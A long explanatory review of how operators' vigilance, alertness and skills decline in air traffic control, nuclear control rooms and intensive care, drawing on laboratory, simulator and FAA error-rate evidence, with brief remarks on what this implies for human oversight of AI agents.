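# Human performance degradation in air traffic control, nuclear plants and intensive care, and what AI governance has taken from it

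## How operators' performance degrades, and the three jobs

Human performance degradation is a decline in how well a trained person does a familiar job. Long watches, lost sleep, too much or too little work, and lack of practice all cause it. It matters most for operators, the people who watch over a dangerous system and have to notice trouble early. The operators covered here are air traffic controllers, nuclear reactor operators, and intensive care nurses and doctors. Researchers and regulators in these fields have measured operators' performance for decades and have based rules about rest, staffing, training and handovers on the results.

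Operators' performance degradation now matters for artificial intelligence because lawmakers and companies rely on human overseers to monitor AI systems and step in when a system goes wrong. For example, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight as a main protection against risk. How far the older findings about operators apply to AI overseers depends on how similar their jobs are.

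### A shift in each job

A controller is responsible for a block of airspace or part of an airport. *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations*, a scientific panel's report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the work of the more than 13,000 US controllers, who handle about 45,000 flights a day. The controller uses radar screens and other displays to build a mental picture of where every aircraft is, projects each path forward and looks for conflicts, in which aircraft would come too close to each other. The controller then gives instructions by radio and listens as the pilot repeats them. Even experienced controllers can miss up to 10% of potential conflicts.

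Handovers happen throughout the shift. When an aircraft is about to leave the sector, the controller sends an electronic request to the next sector's controller, who acknowledges it. The controller also hands over the position itself, normally after no more than two hours, and takes a break.

Most air traffic control facilities are busy between about 6 a.m. and 11 p.m., when a supervisor can add a second or third controller to a crowded sector. Traffic drops overnight, so facilities combine positions and one person covers a larger area. Sometimes only two controllers are on duty in an area, and they take turns to rest. If traffic picks up between midnight and 5 a.m., a controller working alone may suspend handoff acknowledgements, which removes a check during the hours when people are least alert.

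A reactor operator works as part of a crew in a room lined with switches, gauges, screens and alarm panels. *Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies* (Carvalho, Santos and Vidal, 2008) describes a crew of five at a Brazilian plant: a shift supervisor, a foreman, and one operator each for the reactor, the steam and turbine side, and the auxiliary panels. The foreman reads a written procedure aloud, and the operators confirm each instruction, carry it out and report back. Between these tasks they read instruments, keep logs and answer alarms. In an emergency they must work out what is wrong and choose the right procedure.

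The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long treated being present at the controls as a duty in itself. Under its *Guidance on Being Operator at the Controls of a Nuclear Power Plant* (1976), the operator at the controls should not leave the surveillance area, except briefly in an emergency, until a qualified relief has taken over. Plants should also put in writing what the operator and the relief must tell each other. Crews have not always complied. The NRC's *Control Room Staffing Below Minimum Regulatory Requirements* (1995) describes a shift on which both reactor operators left the control room with the plant at power, leaving a senior operator and three trainees to watch it.

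Even a proper handover can omit information the next shift needs. *Safety implications of cultural and cognitive issues in nuclear power plant operation* (Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal, 2006) records a shift change just before a reactor shutdown, when the crew needed to know whether a boiler was ready. The outgoing foreman said it was still being tested. Two hours later, the new foreman could say only that it was "theoretically" available. A colleague who had heard about scaffolding beside the boiler chose to start the backup instead. The previous shift had not tested the backup, and it failed to start. The first boiler was available, and the scaffolding did not affect it.

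Accounts conflict on how eventful it is to monitor a nuclear plant. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Case Study: Nuclear Powerplant Control Room Operators* (1991) describes monitoring tasks that call for low-level, sustained vigilance and no physical activity. But in *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye*, Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000) found that operators at two Canadian plants had to pick out relevant findings from a noisy background rather than spot a faint change on a still one. The fieldwork covered 27 operators over more than 200 hours, according to *Operator monitoring during normal operations*. The operators adapted their displays to remove meaningless changes and make important ones stand out. In *Finishing the Interface Design*, Roth concluded that normal monitoring is closer to problem-solving than to a vigilance task.

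Both descriptions can be right, since small changes are constant and emergencies are rare. One marker of the rare events is the scram, which the NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* defines as the sudden shutting down of a reactor, either automatically or by the operator. Not every scram is dangerous, but the crew has to respond to each one quickly and correctly. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a trade site's compilation of NRC reports, gives a US average of 41 a year over the last five full years. NEI Magazine's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* counts 95 reactors under NRC oversight, so each reactor averages one scram about every two years and four months. If a plant rotates five or six crews, as US plants did in a 1989 survey, each crew would average more than a decade between scrams during its own shifts.

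An intensive care nurse usually looks after one or two critically ill patients. The nurse watches heart rhythm, blood pressure, blood oxygen and breathing on a bedside monitor, and checks the ventilator and drug pumps. The nurse also watches the patient, whose colour or restlessness may change before the readings do. Within limits set by a doctor, the nurse adjusts drugs and oxygen, and calls the doctor if the patient needs more than those limits allow. Doctors cover more patients. They examine each one on rounds, choose treatments and decide whom to admit and whom to move out. At the end of a shift, nurses and doctors tell their replacements what has changed for each patient, which results are outstanding and what might go wrong next.

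Staff spend most of this shift washing and turning patients, drawing blood and recording observations, and alarms interrupt all of this work. Many of the alarms need no action, and staff may start to answer the others slowly or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue.

### How performance falls

During a single watch, people detect fewer rare signals as time passes. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and were measuring it in laboratory experiments by the 1940s. Citing that work in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge wrote that people can keep effective attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it.

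Working rules are looser. US controllers may stay on position for two hours, and experts cited by the Office of Technology Assessment advised nuclear managers to vary operators' tasks at the same interval. The FAA panel wanted the agency to reassess the two-hour limit. The rules may be too lax, but a real watch, with many small changes to pursue, may also hold attention better than a laboratory display. The Canadian fieldwork suggests that it does, although observation and interviews cannot show how many signals the operators missed.

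Across a day or a week, the main cause of decline is fatigue. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, defines it as a "physiological state of reduced mental or physical performance capability" that can impair alertness and the ability to do safety-related work. The definition attributes fatigue to lost sleep, a long time awake, the phase of the body clock, and mental or physical workload. Someone who slept well can therefore still be fatigued at 4 a.m., or at noon after a demanding morning. The definition doesn't set a level of fatigue at which an operator should stop work.

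Some shift patterns combine these causes. On the 2-2-1 schedule, a US controller works two evening shifts, two day shifts and one midnight shift, each starting earlier than the last. The early starts cut into sleep as the week goes on, and the final shift falls when the body normally rests.

A heavy workload also degrades performance, even in a rested operator. According to the FAA panel, controllers with too much to do lose mental capacity and can handle less traffic, and fatigue makes this worse. A tired person may also focus on one urgent problem and neglect everything else, an effect called attentional tunnelling. The panel found no procedure for passing the unaffected aircraft to a colleague when one aircraft has an emergency. Experienced operators do protect themselves to some degree. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* reports that 11 experienced operators, observed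 for about 88 hours in a highly automated nuclear plant, actively regulated their workload to keep it within their capacity.

Too little work is a less obvious problem, which can unmask sleepiness that activity had hidden and let the operator's attention lapse. In *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, Thornburg, Peterse and Liu had 36 people monitor a simulated reactor for four hours, with little to do beyond routine readings and questions until a single alarm. On average, participants spent 49% of the time looking only at the main display and 44% attending to something unrelated. Those without phones or books often looked around the laboratory. The longer the wait before the alarm, the fewer people cleared it, though the group with the longest wait had only thirty minutes left to do so. None had worked in a nuclear plant, and they trained for about 15 minutes, so the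 experiment illustrates underload but doesn't show how badly a licensed crew would do.

Skill decay is the slower loss of an ability, over months or years, through lack of practice, often because a machine now does the task. A break restores attention, sleep relieves fatigue, and extra staff can relieve overload, but none of these restores a forgotten skill.

Any of these declines can damage situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Situation awareness is hard to measure on the job. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that established tests require researchers to freeze a simulation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It is a different sort of failure, because someone who is alert, rested and in practice can still make that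 mistake.

### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of how automation affects operators focuses on lost practice. It comes from Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote about process plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that a designer who regards people as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job. The operator must check that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, take over or call someone more experienced.

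Taking over requires skill with the controls. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new output level in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Operators lose their fine sense of how much to adjust, and when, if they don't use it. After years of monitoring, a former expert may perform like a novice. They will also have to take over just when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual actions, which require more skill than normal running.

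Diagnosis also suffers. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their operators had gained under manual control, which later generations could not acquire. Situation awareness also takes time to build. Manual operators might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who must step in at once acts on very little information.

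Monitoring is harder than it looks. Nobody can watch an uneventful display attentively for long, so an alarm system has to detect problems, and someone must notice when the alarm system fails. Requiring operators to keep a log is a weak safeguard, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The more serious difficulty, according to Bainbridge, is that the operator has "an impossible task". The computer is installed because it can decide faster than a person and weigh more factors, so the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

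The most successful automated systems rarely need a person, so they may require the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. However, no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. She preferred automatic shutdown where a process can be stopped simply and cheaply.

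This short paper relies on reasoning and a modest number of studies, some of which favour automation. In one, pilots facing an aircraft emergency reported more planning with the autopilot on, perhaps because it freed them to think. Bainbridge also accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms gain plenty of experience in their normal work. Her argument is therefore strongest where people seldom step in. It applies well to a reactor crew that goes a decade between scrams. For controllers who separate aircraft themselves all day, and nurses who adjust drugs hour by hour, it applies only to the parts of their work that machines have taken over.

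Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little human direction. They cite studies in which extended use of AI weakened critical thinking and the ability to recognise abnormalities, both of which an overseer needs. Their paper is a position paper, and the evidence is still early. The comparison with Bainbridge's operator, who faced boredom, is also imperfect. An agent can produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them, so its overseer may be overloaded instead.

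### Why these fields measured people

Errors in all three fields can kill, which gives regulators and employers a reason to pay for research. The work also runs round the clock, so someone is always on duty at the hours when people perform worst, and researchers can compare nights with days. All three fields also keep records that researchers can use. The FAA panel could analyse 700,000 work hours and days off from more than 10,000 controllers for January 2024 alone. The NRC compiles its scram data from event reports that plants have to file, and hospitals chart their patients' condition through the night. These records still miss a lot, such as a controller looking away for ten seconds without consequence.

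Different kinds of evidence can answer different questions about operators' performance. Experiments can test whether one cause, such as another hour on watch, lowers performance when other conditions stay the same. Operating records show how often errors happen in real work, provided the errors are counted against the hours or traffic in which they could have happened. Hospital trials compare units or periods with and without a change, such as a new schedule or a better handover, to test whether it makes patients safer. Accident investigators can reconstruct how several weaknesses combined in one event, but they cannot tell how often the same combination causes no harm. Compliance data show whether people keep to written limits, and studies of organisations look at how crews and managers catch individuals' mistakes.

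## Laboratory and simulator experiments

### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrew hunted German submarines in the Bay of Biscay by watching a radar screen for small blips. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed, even though they were experienced and motivated. In 1943 the authorities commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

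Mackworth replaced the radar with a simpler display, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face, one step every second, and the person watching had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. The skips were easy to see for someone looking for them. They happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every hundred moves, so a two-hour watch contained 72.

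*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the National Academies' book *Workload Transition*, reports that detections in Mackworth's experiments fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. People who watched for 30 minutes, rested for 30 and watched again recovered completely. Waiting for a telephone to ring made another group worse overall, but their detections rose sharply when they were told by telephone, after an hour, to try harder. Mackworth told a further group to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display was in a supposed danger zone, but this made no difference.

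The telephone call may have helped mainly because it broke the monotony. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that urging Mackworth's subjects to be especially attentive had no effect, while feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline. It also describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which a 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses.

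Many laboratories have since found a vigilance decrement, including one that gave a computerised clock test to 25 undergraduates and got results equivalent to Mackworth's. The size of the effect is less certain. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) collected 37 studies of simple visual signals and plotted their results against time on watch. The plot showed almost no pattern until Teichner grouped the studies by how well people had detected the signal at the start. On average, the detection rate fell by ten percentage points, with half of the drop within 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35.

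That ten-point average is a rough figure. Few of the studies had properly measured how many signals people could detect before the watch began, so Teichner used the highest score from the first 30 minutes as the baseline. Because scores vary by chance, later ones will tend to fall below that early high even when performance hasn't changed, which exaggerates the decline. Many experimenters also averaged detections over blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, which understates the decline by hiding its steepest part.

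Losses also varied a good deal between studies. They were largest in tasks that kept the eyes moving, such as following a clock hand that swept continuously except for brief pauses. Teichner attributed the extra loss to tired eyes. With this sweeping hand, losses over the watch were fairly small when the pauses lasted 0.6 or 0.8 seconds and very large when they were shorter.

### Lost sensitivity or a stricter threshold

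A person who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling signals from everything else, or may see as well as before but have become less willing to report anything doubtful. The percentage of signals detected doesn't show which explanation is right, and psychologists have argued about them since the early 1960s.

Signal detection theory offers a way to tell them apart. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives a short introduction. Each look at a possible blip gives the operator some amount of evidence that it is real. Real blips produce more evidence on average than random speckle, but both vary, so a strong speckle can look more convincing than a weak blip. The operator reports a blip whenever the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. A hit is a report of a real signal, and a false alarm is a report when no signal is present.

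Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average evidence from signals and the average evidence from non-signals, measured in standard deviations. If both kinds of evidence follow a normal curve with the same spread, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the curve. Suppose an operator begins a watch with 90% hits and 10% false alarms, and an hour later hits have fallen to 70%. What this means depends on the false alarms.

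| | Hits | False alarms | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 90% | 10% | 1.28 | −1.28 | 2.6 |
| Later, with fewer false alarms | 70% | 2% | 0.52 | −2.05 | 2.6 |
| Later, with the same false alarms | 70% | 10% | 0.52 | −1.28 | 1.8 |

If false alarms have fallen from 10% to 2%, the operator can still tell blips from speckle as well as before and has only raised the threshold for reporting a blip. If false alarms have stayed at 10%, the operator has become worse at telling the two apart.

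A watch manager can lower operators' threshold for reporting by telling them to report doubtful signals, though this produces more false alarms. If operators have lost sensitivity, they need a rest, a slower display or a clearer signal.

The first two experimental papers to apply the theory to long watches, both from 1963, had conflicting results. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that only the threshold had moved. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, who used the sweeping clock hand, found that d′ fell. Klein and Feltmate point out that detections did not decline in Broadbent and Gregory's experiment, so it is an odd basis for explaining the decline. By 1977, however, Swets had reviewed the experiments and found that people became steadily stricter in most of them, and that a fall in sensitivity was fairly unusual. When sensitivity did fall, it fell by about 20%.

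Parasuraman then identified when people lose sensitivity to a signal. In a 1979 experiment, people listened either for a tone buried in a burst of noise or for a tone slightly louder than the others. Listeners could do the first task from a single sound, but the second required them to remember the usual tone. Sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Both hits and false alarms declined in every condition, but sensitivity (d′) fell only when sounds came at the faster rate and people had to compare them with a remembered standard.

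A larger analysis in 1995 suggested that the loss was much more common. See and colleagues combined 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, fell in the great majority of them. The average fall was 0.73 on a standardised scale and the median was 0.55. They concluded that people lose some sensitivity in a wide variety of tasks.

Thomson and colleagues challenged this in 2016, partly on arithmetical grounds. In many vigilance tasks people make almost no false alarms, so the number can hardly fall. Suppose someone starts with 90% hits and one false alarm per thousand non-signals. If only the threshold moves and hits drop to 70%, false alarms should drop to about six per hundred thousand. In a block of 500 non-signals, the expected number goes from half a false alarm to almost none, and the experimenter may well count zero both times.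 Because hits have fallen and false alarms look the same, the calculated d′ falls by about 0.8, although sensitivity has not changed.

Thomson and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people watched a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. One group's stream included the names of other animals as lures, which people were more likely to report by mistake. A comparison of responses to the targets and the lures showed that people had become stricter about what they reported but no less sensitive. When the analysis grouped the lures with all the easy non-target words, sensitivity again appeared to fall.

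Fraulini and colleagues replied that Thomson's group had ignored much of the earlier research, and Klein and Feltmate agree. The Thomson group's objection does not apply to the classic studies that produced plenty of false alarms, such as Jane Mackworth and Taylor's, but it does weaken the 1995 analysis to the extent that its studies had few.

Recent work has added another explanation, that people stop looking for a while. Unlike poor sensitivity, these lapses make people miss strong signals as well as weak ones. In 2021 McCarley and Yamani used this difference to separate the causes, varying signal strength and comparing how detection rose with it early and late in the watch. They found lower sensitivity, a stricter threshold and more lapses late in the watch. But when Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to a large set of existing data in 2022, they found evidence of lapses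 rather than lost sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues conclude that only the stricter threshold and the lapses have held up as predictors in studies that followed McCarley and Yamani's.

The decline in detections is therefore much better established than its cause. Klein and Feltmate think lost sensitivity should not be ruled out, and they want researchers to repeat analyses like the 1995 one with methods that avoid the false-alarm problem. Until then, the safest assumption is that a long watch makes people more reluctant to report and more likely to stop paying attention, and that it may also reduce their sensitivity when events are fast and hard to tell apart.

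The design of the experiments may partly explain the stricter threshold. Experimenters commonly give people a short practice session with frequent signals, followed by a long test with few. People begin the test expecting too many signals and report too readily, then adjust as they learn the true rate. In 1978, Craig found strong support for this explanation in 30 published studies. Experienced operators already know that real signals are rare, so they may be reluctant to report from the start and therefore show less of a decline during a watch. That smaller decline would not mean that they miss few signals.

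### Sleep loss and the psychomotor vigilance task

The clock test measures the effect of time on watch in people who are presumably rested. Most researchers now measure fatigue with the psychomotor vigilance task, which Dinges and Powell introduced in 1985. For ten minutes or less, a person watches a small display on which a timer starts at unpredictable moments, and presses a button as soon as it does. The main result is the number of lapses, usually defined as responses that take half a second or longer. People hardly improve with practice, so researchers can repeat the test through a night without confusing fatigue with learning. Even three-minute versions detect the effects of lost sleep.

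The task tests whether someone is awake enough to react when a timer starts running. Because the timer is unmistakable, the task can't show whether they would notice a faint blip or a developing conflict. Some psychologists therefore distinguish "arousal vigilance", the readiness to respond quickly, from "executive vigilance", the detection of rare and important events.

Santhi, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Acute Sleep Deprivation and Circadian Misalignment*, measured reaction time and visual search in simulated shift work. Volunteers worked four day shifts, had a free day, and then worked three nights from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. Lapses rose at night and were worst on the first night. The volunteers also searched crowded displays for a target, such as a block-shaped 5 among mirror-image 2s. At night they spent less time on each extra item and were less accurate (d′ fell). In the harder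 search, accuracy fell most on the first night.

The first-night result is a bad sign for the 2-2-1 schedule. Controllers on that schedule work one midnight shift a week, so every midnight shift is a first night. They also have less time to prepare. Santhi's volunteers had 32 hours between their last day shift and their first night shift, while a controller whose eight-hour shifts each start earlier than the last has less than 16 hours between shifts.

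In *Fitness for Duty* (2011), Basner and Rubinstein tested whether a reaction-time test could predict errors in luggage screening. They kept 36 people awake for 34 hours. Every two hours, the participants took a three-minute psychomotor vigilance task and searched simulated X-ray images of bags for threats. Because the task was shorter than the standard version, the study used a lower reaction-time threshold for a lapse. People with more lapses were worse at finding threats. Cut-offs at 11 and 20 lapses divided the sessions into good, middling and poor screening performance.

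This evidence for a quick check before a shift is encouraging but limited. None of the 36 participants were professional screeners. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that best fitted their own data, and such cut-offs usually do less well with new people. They measured threat detection with A′. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations by McCarley and colleagues in which A′ fell when people became much stricter or much more lenient, even if their true sensitivity stayed the same. Some of the tired participants' apparent loss of detection ability could therefore have been a change in how readily they reported a threat.

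In *The Effects of Napping on Night Shift Performance* (2000), Della Rocco and colleagues tested napping as a remedy with 60 air traffic controllers. The controllers worked three early-morning shifts and then switched to a midnight shift. The researchers randomly assigned them to a two-hour nap, a 45-minute nap or no nap during the midnight shift. Before and after the nap period, the controllers completed a monotonous vigilance test and a computer task that resembled air traffic control.

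By the end of the night, both nap groups did better on the vigilance test than the controllers who had stayed awake, and the two-hour group did better than the 45-minute group. Because the nappers were chosen at random and the longer nap helped more, this is good evidence that the naps caused the improvement. However, scores on the traffic task hardly differed between the three groups, and they showed little of the drop before dawn that the body clock should cause in everyone.

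The traffic task may have been too insensitive, since it was designed to select new controllers. Or it may have been absorbing enough to keep tired people performing, at least for the length of a test session. If so, the results would be most relevant to the quiet hours of a midnight shift.

### Controllers and nuclear crews in simulators

Simulators let researchers test trained operators on tasks close to their own work and stage emergencies that would be unacceptable in a real plant or airspace sector. Researchers have used them to study how handing over some work to pilots or machines affects air traffic controllers.

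*The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2001) tested controllers under "free flight", a system aviation planners were then considering in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only to prevent a conflict. Controllers in the experiment either directed simulated traffic in the usual way or monitored aircraft they did not control. They noticed conflicts later when they only monitored. Giving instructions seems to help controllers keep track of the traffic, because a controller who has just sent an aircraft to a new altitude knows where it is going and why.

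In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced controllers an aid that predicted conflicts. When the aid worked, the controllers were better at detecting conflicts and had a lighter workload. When the aid failed to warn of a conflict, they were less likely to notice it than when they worked without the aid.

Bainbridge had warned that automation would wear away operators' skills over years. These controllers had lost no skill, since they could find the same kind of conflict without the aid. They had relied on the aid and checked less for themselves within a single session, so more practice at manual control would not be enough to fix the problem. Whether controllers should use the aid depends on how often it fails and how many conflicts it catches that they would otherwise miss. The experiment can't settle this, because the aid's failure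 was planned and so doesn't show how often the aid fails in practice.

Researchers also used nuclear simulators to test predictions of human error. Before a plant can estimate its overall risk, specialists in human reliability analysis (HRA) must estimate how likely its crews are to fail at each important action. In the *International HRA Empirical Study*, whose first results came out in 2009, licensed operators in 14 crews handled emergencies in a simulator at Halden, Norway. Separate teams of analysts, using different methods, predicted which actions the crews would find difficult and how often they would fail at them.

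One emergency was a ruptured tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water leak out of the reactor's cooling circuit. The crew has to work out which generator is leaking and isolate it. In a straightforward version, one of the 14 crews failed to do so in the time allowed. In a harder version, a second fault hid the usual signs of the leak, and seven crews failed. Half of the crews then had to deal with a relief valve that was stuck partly open while its indicator showed it closed, and all seven failed to isolate it in time. The other seven had an indicator that correctly showed the valve open, and none failed.

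The crews with the misleading indicator were as well trained as the others and had the same time limit, but their display gave them false information. An estimate of the reliability of "a reactor crew" based on one version of this task would be badly wrong for the other.

The analysts were better at predicting which actions would be hard than how often crews would fail. Their probabilities for the same action varied widely, sometimes even between teams using the same method, and many were too optimistic about the hardest actions. Some variation is understandable, because an analyst has to guess how a crew will interpret a confusing set of instruments. But a plant's risk estimate contains a single number for each action, and these results suggest that this number may depend heavily on who did the analysis.

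Fourteen crews are too few to check the analysts' smaller probabilities. If no crew fails at an action, the true chance of failure could still be as high as about 19%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Predictions of one failure in a thousand and one in ten would both be consistent with that result. The study therefore tested predictions well for difficult actions but poorly for easy ones, which make up much of an operator's work. Because of the time limits, a crew that did the right thing slightly late could also be counted as having failed.

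### How far the results apply to real work

Signals are far more frequent in the laboratory than in most real watches. A typical vigilance experiment has around 30 an hour, while scrams at a US reactor are usually years apart. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, and people trained with frequent signals do better afterwards than those trained with few. Laboratory subjects may therefore detect a larger share of signals than operators would. Operators' detection would not necessarily decline faster over a watch, however, because some of the laboratory decline comes from people discovering that signals are rarer than they expected.

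Laboratory signals also tend to disappear quickly. The skip of Mackworth's pointer was over in a second. By 1971 Broadbent had concluded that detections do not decline when the signal stays in view. On a real radar display, two aircraft on converging paths remain visible for minutes, and a nuclear alarm usually stays lit until someone acknowledges it. For signals like these, a lapse of a few seconds normally delays detection rather than preventing it. The delay can still matter. In one two-hour experiment, 52 people watching a simulated radar display that always showed 16 targets took longer to notice changes as the session went on.

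Real displays are also more complicated, and experiments with complicated displays conflict. Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once and found that performance began to fall almost immediately. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources of signals and found little or no decline over several hours, though people missed many signals throughout. Nobody has fully explained the difference. Hemmerich and colleagues reserve "vigilance" for tasks like driving on an empty motorway, where little happens, and use "sustained attention" for tasks like driving in city traffic at rush hour. A controller does both kinds of work in the same week, and the clock test is a better guide to performance on the midnight shift than during the afternoon peak.

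Most laboratory subjects are novices, and some of their decline may disappear with training. Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until they could recognise the signals without effort, and their performance then stayed steady throughout the watch. This kind of practice requires signals that look the same each time, so a controller can learn to recognise a familiar type of conflict, but a reactor crew can't learn to recognise a combination of faults that it has never seen. Teichner, who had been a subject in many vigilance experiments, suspected that repeated sessions also made people care less.

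The research began because wartime aircrew were missing submarines when lives depended on spotting them, so the problem can't be a product of bored students. This weakens the objection that the stakes in the laboratory were low. A student loses nothing by missing a skip of the pointer and might well try harder if more were at stake, but it is hard to say whether high stakes make the decline smaller, because nobody compared the aircrew's detections with a proper count of the submarines they flew over.

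People who know that researchers are watching them may be more careful than usual. A bigger problem in simulators is that they also know something is going to happen. A crew that travels to Halden for a study expects an emergency, and probably a strange one. On an ordinary night at the plant, the same crew expects nothing and may spend the first minutes of a real emergency assuming that an instrument is faulty. Simulator results are therefore likely to overstate how quickly operators notice trouble. They should be more reliable on what operators do after noticing it, because by then the crew in the plant also knows about the emergency.

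All of this makes it risky to base working rules directly on laboratory curves. Detections in Mackworth's clock test fell fastest in the first 30 minutes, but that doesn't prove that the two-hour limit on a controller's time in position should be cut to 30 minutes. The experiments make a better case for short interruptions, signals that stay on the screen until someone deals with them, and extra care during a first night shift or with a new automatic aid. They also leave out some causes of error. Controllers make many of their errors soon after taking over a position, before a vigilance decrement has had time to develop. The clock test doesn't reproduce this period, because someone watching a single pointer has no traffic picture to build.

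## Error and alertness records from air traffic control

US controllers make more of their recorded errors in the first half hour after taking over a position than in any later half hour. This seems to be the reverse of what would happen if their attention faded at work as it does in laboratory vigilance tests, since they should then make more errors late in a stint at the radar.

"Operational error" is the older US term for an event in which a controller lets aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. For en route traffic, which is flying between airports, the minimum is typically five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Most breaches are small. In *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors*, Bailey (2012) sorted 1,293 errors by how much of the required separation was left at the closest point. The aircraft kept at least three-quarters of it in 81% of cases and less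 than about a third in only 15 cases.

Della Rocco (1999), in *The Role of Shiftwork and Fatigue in Air Traffic Control Operational Errors*, examined 3,222 FAA records from 1988 to early 1994 from en route centres and the terminal radar facilities that handle aircraft near airports. The records included some deviations, in which an aircraft strays into another controller's airspace. Controllers made 46% of these errors within 30 minutes of taking over a position, with the highest count in the first 15. In 47% of cases, they had just come back from a break. About 80% of the errors happened between 8 a.m. and 7 p.m., and more happened in the first half of a shift than in the second.

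The early cluster also appears in other years. Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues (2006), in *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature*, reviewed documents going back to 1960 and found that errors were concentrated in the first 20 minutes at en route centres, terminal radar facilities and towers. Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough (2008), in *En Route Operational Errors*, examined 1,965 en route errors from 2001 to 2004 and found more in the first ten minutes than in any other ten-minute period.

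### Counts and rates

More errors may occur in a period because controllers are more likely to err then, or because more of them are working. To determine which, researchers need to know the exposure, the amount of work or time in which an error could have happened.

The share of errors that happen early in a stint doesn't show whether the error rate is higher then, unless we also know how long stints last. Suppose half of all errors happen in the first 30 minutes on position. If every stint lasted 60 minutes, those 30 minutes would also be half of the time worked, and the error rate would be the same in both halves. If every stint lasted two hours, half of the errors would fall in the first quarter of the time and half in the other three quarters, so the early rate would be three times the later one.

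For years nobody could say which was true. Della Rocco had no exposure data, and neither did Bailey's team in 2008, because agreements between managers and staff kept records of error-free work from researchers. Bailey later obtained these records for 2006, covering 1,397,206 stints at the six en route centres with the most errors, where radar controllers made 290 errors that year. The average stint lasted 55 minutes, close to the first of the two imaginary cases.

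Errors were most common in the first ten minutes of a stint, and exposure may help explain this even though controllers most often signed off between 40 and 50 minutes. A controller who leaves after 50 minutes has also worked the first ten, so the errors in each period have to be compared with the number of controllers still on position at that point. All 1.4 million stints included a first minute, about 681,000 went past 50 minutes, and only 66,000 went past 110.

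Bailey did this for ten-minute periods. Grouped into half hours, the figures are as follows.

| Time on position | Errors | Share of all errors | Share of exposure | Errors per 100,000 ten-minute periods worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 minutes | 145 | 50% | 48% | 3.8 |
| 30–60 minutes | 85 | 29% | 33% | 3.3 |
| 60–90 minutes | 47 | 16% | 14% | 4.1 |
| 90–120 minutes | 11 | 4% | 4% | 3.4 |

The other two errors came after more than two hours. Although the counts fall steeply, the rate hardly changes, from 3.8 in the first half hour to 3.5 for all the time after it. Chance alone would often produce a difference of that size.

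Bailey interpreted the results differently and suggested that controllers are most vulnerable after a long time on position. The error rate was highest between 110 and 120 minutes, but that figure is based on four errors, when the average rate would have produced two or three. Bailey also noticed a rise between 60 and 80 minutes and wondered whether it reflected mental fatigue, but warned that the data were too limited to support a conclusion.

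The risk of an error over a whole stint is about 21 per 100,000, or one error in every 4,800 stints. Bailey's figure of four errors per 100,000 sign-ons, which Darby (2012) repeats in *Four Degrees of Separation*, is easy to misread because it is the risk in an average ten minutes.

Exposure therefore explains most or all of the early cluster, at least at these six centres. The figures also show no sign of a vigilance decrement, and a large one should be visible. In Teichner's collection of experiments, detections fell by about ten percentage points within 35 minutes. That would double the number of signals missed by someone who starts by catching 90% of them, and if errors rose in proportion, the later error rate would be about twice the early one.

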